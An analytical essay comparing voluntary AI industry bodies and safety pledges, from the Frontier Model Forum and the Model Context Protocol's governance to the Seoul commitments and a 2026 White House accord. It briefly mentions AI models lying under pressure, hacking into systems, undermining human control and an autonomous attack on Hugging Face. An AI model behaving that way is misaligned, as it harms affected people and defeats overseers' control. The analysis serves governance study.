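### Are AI developers hostages of each other?

A serious accident at one AI company could bring new restrictions on all of them and frighten away customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, includes the damage an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the industry's reputation among the problems developers would have to solve together. American companies discussed a common standards body after the break-in at Hugging Face, which gives this account limited support.

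However, a rival's accident may also be good for business. Most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so the others shared in the damage from Three Mile Island but won no customers from it. An AI company's customers can often switch to a competitor within days. If a rival would gain more in new business from an accident than it would lose through new restrictions and lost trust, it has no financial reason to help prevent the accident. No company would gain from an accident grave enough to stop the whole industry, so the hostage argument is strongest for catastrophes and weak for ordinary failures.

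Competition also makes peer inspection harder for AI developers. Engineers from one utility could inspect another's control room and use what they learned at their own plants, to everybody's benefit. An engineer who inspected a rival AI developer's training methods and unreleased models in similar detail would learn things his employer could use against that rival. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, already has members share some safety information, but an INPO-style inspection would require them to share much more. Independent inspectors could keep secrets better, but they might know less about how the newest systems work and would have less influence than a colleague from another company.

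Nuclear inspectors also had a fairly settled idea of good practice. American reactors varied in design more than those of some other countries, but nearly all were one of two broad types, and an experienced operator could recognise poor maintenance or careless training at any of them. AI developers still disagree about which dangers to test for and what a reassuring result would look like. They also differ in what they could fix after an inspection. A company can withdraw a closed model, just as a regulator can close a reactor, but nobody can shut down the copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

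A mutual insurer for AI developers could reproduce one of INPO's supports. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues for a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual one, that would cover a few major developers against catastrophes. Insurance can make policyholders careless because someone else pays for the damage, so the insurer would have to inspect its members and charge the riskier ones more. He thinks such an insurer is unlikely to form unless the law requires developers to buy cover.

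Some American states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, so many nuclear operators now compete with one another to sell power. INPO has continued to operate, so competition evidently need not destroy a body of this kind once it exists. But when those markets opened, INPO had been inspecting plants for nearly two decades, and its members still needed a federal licence and insurance. AI developers would have to start their inspections while already competing, and no American agency licenses their models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors.

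## Three voluntary AI bodies compared

AI developers belong to several voluntary bodies, but none inspects its members the way INPO inspects nuclear plants. The Partnership on AI brings companies together with universities and campaign groups. The Frontier Model Forum is a small group of large developers, and the Agentic AI Foundation maintains technical standards that let AI products from different companies work together. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are leading members of both the Forum and the Foundation. If these five companies agree quickly in one and slowly in the other, the difference is probably due more to the subject than to the membership.

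### Companies and campaigners in one partnership

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the companies that formed the Partnership on AI in September 2016. By October 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). Its members included Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known sellers of facial recognition, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International, which had led or supported efforts to ban the technology.

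The Partnership publishes research, educational material and position papers, none of which binds its members. Its staff write the position papers, and VentureBeat noted that the Partnership rarely reveals which members contributed to them. Because staff do the writing, members don't have to negotiate each line, but readers can't tell whether a given member, such as Amazon, agrees with a paper.

By 2020 the Partnership had argued for special visas for AI researchers and against using algorithms to assess defendants before trial. On facial recognition it had published an educational resource but taken no position on whether anyone should use the technology. The membership was equally mixed on all three questions, but the large companies stood to lose more on facial recognition. A ban would have taken a product away from Amazon and Microsoft, whereas pretrial software was a small matter for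 most of the large companies, and they had good reason to want visas for researchers.

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, had joined about a year earlier. It wrote then, in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to accompany them. It resigned in October 2020. Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had a shrinking role in the Partnership, and that membership had neither changed the companies' attitudes nor led them to consult campaigners systematically. It also blamed a "lack of consensus and radically differing views" for publications that it could not use. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments, red lines, and an outright ban on biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. It rejected approaches that weigh risks case by case or let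 companies experiment under relaxed supervision.

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. As evidence of progress, she cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection contest that the Partnership oversaw. She also thought that its work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name them. On facial recognition, she told VentureBeat that the Partnership judged case by case where it could have the most impact, and was not always in the best position to take a stance.

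More time would probably not have settled this dispute, because Access Now objected to the technology itself, and evidence on error rates would not have answered that objection. The members might have agreed on a much narrower statement. In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft had each announced a temporary halt to sales of facial recognition to police. The Partnership could have endorsed such a halt without asking either vendor for anything new, though Access Now would presumably have found it far too weak.

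The campaign groups that stayed gave up little by staying, since they could still press city councils and state legislatures for bans whatever the Partnership published. Vendors could also keep selling, so neither side had much reason to make concessions inside the Partnership. A month after Access Now left, the Partnership announced the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems. Companies and campaigners could both use it without first agreeing on which products to ban.

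### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's members are all companies, so it has no campaigners to satisfy. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still its only members in June 2026, when its executive director testified to a committee of Congress (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company can qualify without having the best model of the moment. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must also:

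- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing them;
- show that it has safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release;
- support safety research, including evaluations by third parties;
- take part in the Forum's work and help to pay for it for at least three years.

These membership conditions remove some disagreements in advance, because a company whose leaders dismiss the danger would have to say the opposite in public to join.

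Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral and all Chinese developers are outside the Forum. It is unclear whether xAI ever applied. In May 2026, xAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated existing agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Amazon and Meta belong to the Forum but were not among those five companies. A developer may be willing to show an unreleased model to a government laboratory but not to discuss its weaknesses with competitors, or the reverse.

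The Frontier Model Forum's board has one representative from each member. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six representatives, four of whom work in policy, public affairs or global affairs. Members' fees fund the organisation, whose operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The Forum gives no voting rule in its annual report or on its membership page. Such a rule would matter little for much of its work, since a company that lost a vote on good practice could ignore the resulting paper.

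The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete agreement is about sharing information. The founders gave the Forum this task at its launch, and all six members signed the agreement twenty months later, in March 2025. The members' experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining its scope and arranging legal protection, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It permits but does not require members to share this information.

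The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, information on security flaws and improved safety protocols. The Forum also planned a trial of sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. The Forum did not say how much members had exchanged or which safeguards they had changed as a result, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the arrangement is.

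A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a warning can help the recipient a great deal while doing the sender little harm. A company has more to lose by reporting its own failures. The attack on Hugging Face involved offensive hacking and autonomous behaviour, both of which the agreement covers, but a member in OpenAI's position could still choose what to tell its rivals.

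### Shared terms and different thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published by the end of July 2026. Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles. Many of the briefs supply a common vocabulary. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), for example, explains why these three activities need separate arrangements. Such work has some value, since the IETF's AI Preferences group got stuck over vocabulary, but a company can adopt the terms without changing what it does.

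Members have also paid for research. The Forum's founding companies and several philanthropic donors supported a $12 million AI Safety Fund, which gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One result is a 322-question test on practical virology. Regulators and any developer can use it to see whether a model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work, but developers don't have to act on the score.

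The Forum came closest to a common limit in a May 2025 brief on biological risks. The Forum's annual report describes an emerging consensus on a core threshold at which a model "may" need further assessment or stronger safeguards, a wording that leaves the decision to each company.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) shows in more detail where agreement stopped. All six members had a safety framework, and each covered at least two of three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and models that act autonomously in harmful ways. They also had a similar structure. When a model reaches a dangerous capability, the company assesses whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough to continue training or release the model.

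The companies differed on what to compare the remaining risk with. A fixed baseline is the world at some past date, such as 2023. A marginal baseline is the world with the tools already available, including rivals' models, so only the risk a new model adds counts. The table gives each company's position in June 2025.

| Company | How other models affected its assessment or safeguards |
|---|---|
| Amazon | It asked whether a model gave materially more help than other public research and existing tools |
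| Anthropic | It assessed risk before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider the safeguards it required if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google | It could lower security levels for a model no more capable than widely available ones that had caused no severe harm, and its adoption of some measures could depend on whether others adopted them |
| Meta | It asked whether a model made possible outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not |
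| Microsoft | It counted only the help a model gave beyond existing tools, including open-weight models |
| OpenAI | It could adjust safeguards if a rival released a similar system without comparable ones, provided this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm |

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to remain more cautious than the rival in question, and OpenAI also promised to announce any such adjustment.

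To see why the baseline matters, suppose a company may release any model that adds less than 5 units of risk. Six companies each want to release a model that adds 4 units to whatever is already available. Under a marginal baseline, all six models pass and the total risk rises by 24 units. Under a fixed baseline, the second model fails because, together with the first, it would put the risk 8 units above the starting point. The Forum calls the gradual increase under a marginal baseline "risk creep".

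A fixed baseline also has a drawback. If the company with the second model holds it back and a less careful rival then releases a similar one, the company that held back loses customers without making anyone safer. Google wrote that the social value of some safeguards is much lower if other developers do not adopt them. Open-weight models make the problem worse, because once a company publishes a capable one, companies that use a marginal baseline can permanently count its capabilities as already available.

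The Forum called the choice of baseline an open question that would benefit from common practice across the industry. One approach it mentioned is for developers to commit to safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current level, and to share enough information to show what that level is. This might stop standards from falling, but it would not raise them.

### A protocol that rivals adopted

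In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's database. Without a common protocol, connecting five AI products to 20 tools may require 100 separate connectors. With one, each product and each tool needs to support only the protocol, which takes 25 implementations.

Anthropic's main rivals adopted MCP within about a year. The Linux Foundation (2025) reports that by December 2025, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, and that developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, which are programs that offer a tool or a data source through the protocol. Anthropic published a working design, and rivals and developers each decided whether to use it, without needing a committee's approval.

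Anthropic then transferred ownership of MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, announced on 9 December 2025. The new foundation is named after AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed goose, a program for building agents. Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI became Platinum members. Each membership cost $350,000, according to Willison (2025) in *Agentic AI Foundation*. Eight such payments total $2.8 million, close to the Forum's entire revenue in 2025, so money is unlikely to explain much of the difference in results.

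The Foundation started with 49 members, and Meta and xAI were not among them. It had 146 members by February 2026 and 305 by October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The later arrivals included Huawei and Ant Group from China, several banks, and the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. If a varied membership alone prevented agreement, the Foundation should have had far more trouble than the Forum.

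The Foundation avoids much of that trouble by keeping most members out of most decisions. Its governing board sets the Foundation's strategy and the governance structure for its projects. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that the board appointed a technical committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, to set requirements for new projects and review proposals to add them. Nalley, who works for Amazon's cloud division, chairs the board. Members at every level can join working groups on subjects such as security and identity, but these groups only make proposals.

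MCP's maintainers, the engineers who look after the project, decide what goes into the protocol. Anthropic and its collaborators set up a formal process for these decisions in July 2025, before the donation. *Governance for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) explains that anyone can submit a proposal, which maintainers review and may sponsor. A group of Core Maintainers meets every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. The roles belong to individuals rather than their employers, so that no company can capture the project, and a Platinum membership does not give a company a vote on technical proposals.

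Anthropic nevertheless retains a good deal of influence. Model Context Protocol's *Governance Succession and Amendment* describes the Lead Maintainers, who appoint and remove the Core Maintainers, as "benevolent dictators for life" (BDFLs), a half-joking term for founders who have the last word in an open-source project. According to Model Context Protocol's *Maintainer update* (2026), Den Delimarsky of Anthropic became a Lead Maintainer in April 2026, joining David Soria Parra, who also works there. Rivals may tolerate this because the protocol is open source, so they could develop their own version of it if Anthropic abused its position. Anthropic also cannot easily change the governance rules alone, because an amendment requires a comment period of at least five days, a recorded vote of the Core Maintainers and the approval of a Linux Foundation company.

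In January 2026, seven weeks after the Foundation's launch, the project released MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool display forms, charts and other interactive elements inside a conversation. OpenAI already had its own system for building such apps, and independent developers had another. OpenAI and Anthropic combined the ideas into a single standard, which ChatGPT and Claude both support. Nalley, who has an interest in saying so, credits the move to neutral governance, and it may well have helped. But the move cannot explain why rivals first adopted MCP, because they did so while Anthropic still controlled it.

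### Why a connector was easier than a threshold

The most important difference between the three bodies is what happens to a company that ignores what they produce.

| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 100 in 2020, over half of them non-profit or civic groups | 6 large developers | 305 organisations |
| Who writes the text | Staff, with contributions from members | Staff, with members' experts | Maintainers of each project |
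| Main output | Position papers, research, an incident database | Briefs, reports, research grants, information sharing | Protocols and software |
| Cost to a member of ignoring it | Little | Little | Its products no longer work with others' |

MCP, like the IETF's protocols, is a compatibility standard, which a company usually wants to follow as long as others do. A safety standard limits the harm a product may cause, often to people who neither make nor buy it. A company may want all its rivals to follow a safety standard and still gain by breaking that standard itself.

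Two companies, A and B, might face the following invented payoffs.

| Situation | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both use A's connector | 10 | 8 |
| Each uses its own connector | 4 | 4 |
| Both test their models for six weeks | 8 | 8 |
| Only A tests | 3 | 9 |
| Neither tests | 5 | 5 |

B would prefer both to use its connector, but once A's is in general use, B would lose 4 by leaving, so nobody has to police the agreement. Vested interest in Farrell and Simcoe's sense is also low, at 0.25, because the winner gets only a quarter more than the loser. At the discount rate used earlier, a company with a proposal of quality 0.8 would hold out for about six months instead of two years.

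With testing, B gains 1 by skipping the test if A tests, and 2 if A skips it too. A is in the same position, so neither tests and each gets 5, although both would prefer 8. A penalty of more than 2 for skipping would make testing the better choice for both, but enforcing it would require powers to detect skipped tests and impose the penalty, which none of the three bodies has.

Real safety rules also cost some companies more than others, though the table uses equal figures. So even if all the companies wanted a binding rule, they would have to bargain over whose version to adopt.

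Compatibility does not guarantee quick agreement. Companies with rival products delayed the IETF's standards, even though those are mostly about compatibility too. Anthropic had made MCP open source, so rivals could adopt it without paying Anthropic. The comparison of speeds is also rough, because companies adopted MCP one at a time, whereas the Forum's information-sharing agreement needed six signatures.

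Some safety measures are easy to agree on for the same reason as connectors. MCP lets programs connect to services that have never dealt with them before, which lets attackers try to trick users into granting access. Maintainers have been working on better ways to identify the programs. A company that doesn't fix this problem endangers its own customers, so it has reason to act even if its rivals are slow to do so. Responsible Care likewise worked better against accidents than against pollution. Agreement is harder for AI developers when the company that takes a precaution bears the cost and others get most of the benefit.

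### Mandate, antitrust and disagreement

The Forum's modest output might have little to do with disagreement. Its founders asked it to identify good practice, support research and standards, and help members share information (Frontier Model Forum, *Our mission*). They did not ask it to write rules or punish anyone, so it would be unfair to call the lack of binding thresholds a failure. But the members wrote that mandate and could extend it. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were instead reportedly planning a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They may have wanted a body more independent of its members, or may have doubted that all six Forum members would accept one with real powers.

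Antitrust caution is a stronger explanation for part of the record. Competitors that jointly decide when to release products take a legal risk. The Forum's members spent a year with their lawyers before they would share even security information, and in June 2026 Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what they can share under antitrust and export control law. The same caution probably discourages them from setting a common threshold for holding back a model. A shared connector raises less suspicion because it makes it easier for customers to switch products. The law may account for some of the difference between the Forum and the Agentic AI Foundation.

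Neither the mandate nor legal caution explains the dispute over baselines. The Forum could have recommended a baseline in a voluntary paper, which would have been well within its mandate to identify good practice and carried less legal risk than a binding agreement. Instead, it described the options, listed six different answers and left the question open. Some variety was to be expected because the companies had written their frameworks separately, but Google and Anthropic said explicitly that their actions could depend on their rivals. Most likely, the mandate explains why the Forum has no penalties, legal caution explains much of the delay in sharing information, and conflicting interests explain why members use the same terms but have not agreed on a threshold.

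A formal standard may test this. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States, invited industry, government, academics and civil society to help write a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that an accredited committee, INCITS, is developing the framework by consensus and that Meserole has endorsed the project. The Forum's members will have to discuss thresholds there with outsiders, perhaps including some of the campaigners they do not meet in the Forum. If the committee cannot agree on a baseline either, it can still publish a standard that, like the Responsible Care codes, specifies which procedures companies should have but sets no limit on the risk.

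## Two broad pledges: Seoul in 2024 and the White House accord in 2026

Someone drafts a pledge and each company decides separately whether to sign it, so a pledge needs no board, staff or voting rule. This makes pledges quick and brings in companies that would be unlikely to share a committee. Sixteen AI companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. In September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Both texts had to suit developers of closed and open-weight models, and companies that disagree about how dangerous AI is.

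### What the companies signed in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, six months after the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England. Nine of the original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, bringing the total to twenty.

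Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, explain how it would reduce them, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The most important clause requires each company to set out the point at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The clause doesn't list any dangers or give a figure. Companies should seek advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", but each company decides what is intolerable.

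Suppose one company would hold back a model if it saw a one in a million chance that the model would cause mass deaths, and another would do so only at one in a thousand. Both can sign the clause and keep their word, although the second accepts a thousand times as much risk.

The commitments also promise that a company will "in the extreme" not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. No later pledge that Meta or Google signed goes as far in its wording. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and therefore when this promise applies. It may also revise its approach as the science develops, if it explains the change publicly. Hovi and Sprinz pointed out that a strict common rule can survive after its members lose enthusiasm if nobody can change it without the others' consent. The Seoul thresholds lack that protection because each company can rewrite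 its own.

Some companies also failed to do what they had promised. METR counted 12 companies with a published framework in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Mistral and Zhipu had not published one, and xAI had published only a draft. xAI promised a final version within three months, but missed that deadline too and finished the document in August. None of these companies faced a formal penalty.

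Vague wording also makes it hard to show that a company has broken a promise. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaching the commitments, because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the accompanying safety information only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring them. The companies that signed the commitments had promised public transparency but set no deadline for it, so neither side could prove its case.

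### Five frameworks under one promise

The frameworks show how differently companies interpret the same clause. Developers revise these documents often, so each row below gives the date of the version it describes.

| Company and version | Dangers covered | How it sets thresholds | What follows when a model crosses one | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by models, automated research | Descriptions of dangerous capabilities | A risk report on whether the safeguards are good enough | External reviewers for some risk reports |
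| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | "High" if a model makes known routes to severe harm easier, "critical" if it opens new ones | Safeguards before release at "high", and during development as well at "critical" | Third-party tests where OpenAI thinks a release warrants them |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, models that undermine human control | A "critical capability level" for each danger | Tighter security and a safety review before release | Outside experts and governments where Google thinks it appropriate |
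| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Whether a model would make a specific catastrophe possible | No release at "high" risk, and a halt to development at "critical" | Outside experts help to work out the scenarios |
| xAI, August 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Scores on named tests | Further safeguards before release | Selected outsiders may see more than the public does |

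All five lists cover biological and chemical weapons. A company has little to gain from a model that can help with such weapons, and could lose a great deal if the model does help. The lists otherwise differ. OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks in April 2025, and Google added harmful manipulation five months later. Meta's list did not cover AI that automates AI research, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all treat as a separate danger.

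xAI had the most precise thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, a model had to answer fewer than one in twenty of the requests it was supposed to refuse. For loss of control, xAI used a test of whether models lie under pressure, and a model could pass if it lied in just under half the cases. An outsider could check either figure, which is more than can be said for most of the other frameworks, but the second is a very low bar. A precise threshold can still be a lenient one.

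Meta's framework focuses mainly on the decision to release a model. That suits a company that has often published its models' parameters and cannot recall them. A developer of closed models can rely more on safeguards that operate after release.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also reserved the right to do less if their rivals did, as the Frontier Model Forum's comparison showed. xAI instead allowed itself to release a model that scored badly on a test for a particular danger if it expected the benefits to outweigh the harm, for example because the model would help defenders of computer systems more than attackers.

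Anthropic's framework has changed the most. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The version in force since 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic publishes safety roadmaps and regular risk reports instead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training while others carried on.

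Kaplan has a point, since the world gets nearly the same models if one careful company stops and four others don't. But only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others. If every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would have to pause at any given time, and in a close race none would.

It is hard to say whether the revision is compatible with what Anthropic signed in Seoul. The promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the threshold had no exception for a close race. But the signatories had left themselves free to change their approach as long as they announced the change and gave their reasons, and Anthropic did both.

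### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A company earns a high score by, for example, stating its risk tolerance as a number and explaining how its capability thresholds follow from that number.

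The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on risk, specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, or searched systematically for dangers nobody had thought of. Earlier ratings by SaferAI, the French non-profit behind the study, gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18, according to a *Time* report of July 2025.

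The researchers also calculated that a company would score 52 per cent if it copied the best existing practice among the 12 companies on each criterion. A rough calculation from the published range shows that a binding common rule that all 12 would accept without changing their practice could score no more than 8 per cent, because on each criterion it would be no better than the lowest-scoring company.

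These figures rate companies' written frameworks, and a company's actual safety practice may be better or worse than its framework suggests. Choosing and weighting the 65 criteria also involved judgement, and SaferAI campaigns for the kind of numerical risk management that its criteria reward. Some readers will find it odd that Meta, whose framework covered fewer dangers, scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind. Still, only a very different weighting would turn 35 per cent into a good mark.

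### Six signatures on one page

All six companies that signed the White House accord had also signed the Seoul commitments. According to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*, Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Seoul commitments but not the accord.

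The accord came 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems and 17 days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. That is far faster than the IETF or the Frontier Model Forum's lawyers usually work. AI Central, a newsletter critical of the companies, counted only 308 words in the accord.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company is to take four measures:

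- "Implement robust internal controls" to monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- "Empower an internal team" to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
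- "Designate an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal team and the auditors, and see that the company fixes what they find.

The White House accord uses firm verbs ("implement", "empower" and "designate"), but they apply to processes, and none of its four measures specifies a capability at which a company must hold a model back. Each company can decide how "robust" its controls need to be, much as it can interpret "adequately" in the Seoul text. Under the third measure, an auditor checks whether the controls work as the company intended, so a company can pass with modest controls if those are what it intended. Outside audits in the chemical industry had a similar weakness.

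AI Central objects that the document uses "should" throughout. The passages that The Western Journal quotes hardly use the word, though it may well introduce the list of measures. The signatories end more firmly, stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it.

The accord imposes no penalties and creates no new legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also provides no common auditor or single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Unlike most constitutions, the accord does not specify who decides whether someone has broken it.

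The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments on thresholds but stronger on supervision. In Seoul, the companies promised to stop if they could not keep risks below a limit, but they promised only to explain how outsiders took part in their risk assessments, "if at all". In Washington, they dropped the limit and the promise to stop, but accepted an outside auditor and a board committee. They also specifically addressed models that break into other people's systems, which had seemed a remote problem in 2024 but had since happened.

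The terms also suited the two least likely signatories, Meta and Nvidia. Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against a shared standards body. Under the accord, Meta hires its own auditor and reports to its own board, and Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step". The duties cover the training and deployment of frontier models, so they apply to the models Nvidia develops but not to its much larger business of selling chips. A limit on the pace of training would have affected chip sales too.

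Amodei and David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, supported the same text for nearly opposite reasons. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Sacks took it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility. The text allows both interpretations. The signatories agreed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which supporters of regulation can read as a promise of more, while opponents can point to the word "may". The disagreement about values and facts that would have prevented a stricter text remains, and the companies will have to face it when they write their standards.

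### The dates set in December

The White House set up a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to follow up the accord. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for answering questions about how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also commissioned a report on three groups of risks: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

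On 3 December the task force and the six companies met and agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes much of the White House statement. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes the part on technical controls more fully.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do | What the reported terms leave open |
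|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | When the auditor must finish, and what counts as passing |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor models' alignment in critical areas | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their internal controls | How strict the standards must be, and whether all six will share them |
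| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance with the accord | Whether anyone outside will see the result |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It does add some, because in September an outsider could not have said that a company was late, whereas from 1 January 2027 outsiders will be able to ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor. But some commitments are weaker than others. The companies "committed to having in place" the minimum standards, while they only "will aim to" convene the board committees, and the second December deadline is for announcing further dates.

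Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the companies face no clear penalty for missing a deadline and that no date exists for completing an audit. Faisal also reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. If so, the arrangement is a little awkward, because neither Nvidia nor xAI was a member of the Forum in June 2026, while Amazon and Microsoft were members but have not signed the accord. The Forum will have to either speak for companies outside it or admit them, and admitting xAI in particular would make its membership more varied.

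The meeting took place 65 days after the signing. It is too early to know whether the companies will keep to the dates, the first of which falls four weeks after the meeting. xAI's late framework in 2025 suggests that missing a deadline does a company little harm when the only penalty is embarrassment, although embarrassing the White House may do more harm than embarrassing the organisers of a summit.

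### Paris and Dumfries House

A smaller and more like-minded group can promise more. In November 2026, ten AI companies and the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, names Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warning of dangers, follow common technical standards, and shut systems down when something goes wrong.

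The promise to shut systems down has no counterpart among the accord's four measures, and it would be awkward for a company that publishes its models' parameters. Google and Meta have not signed, nor have the American and Chinese governments. Open-weight models cannot fully explain the companies' absence, because Mistral publishes many of its own and signed, while Google keeps its leading models closed. A company that had just signed an accord with a President who opposes restrictions on AI may also have seen little advantage in signing a second text that his government stayed out of, although Anthropic and OpenAI signed both.

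BetaKit notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the Paris call, so it may be stricter only in its wording. Others can still join. By the logic of Tsebelis's winset, the signatories could agree on more because they did not need the agreement of Google and Meta, two large companies that might have objected, but the promise therefore covers neither company's models.

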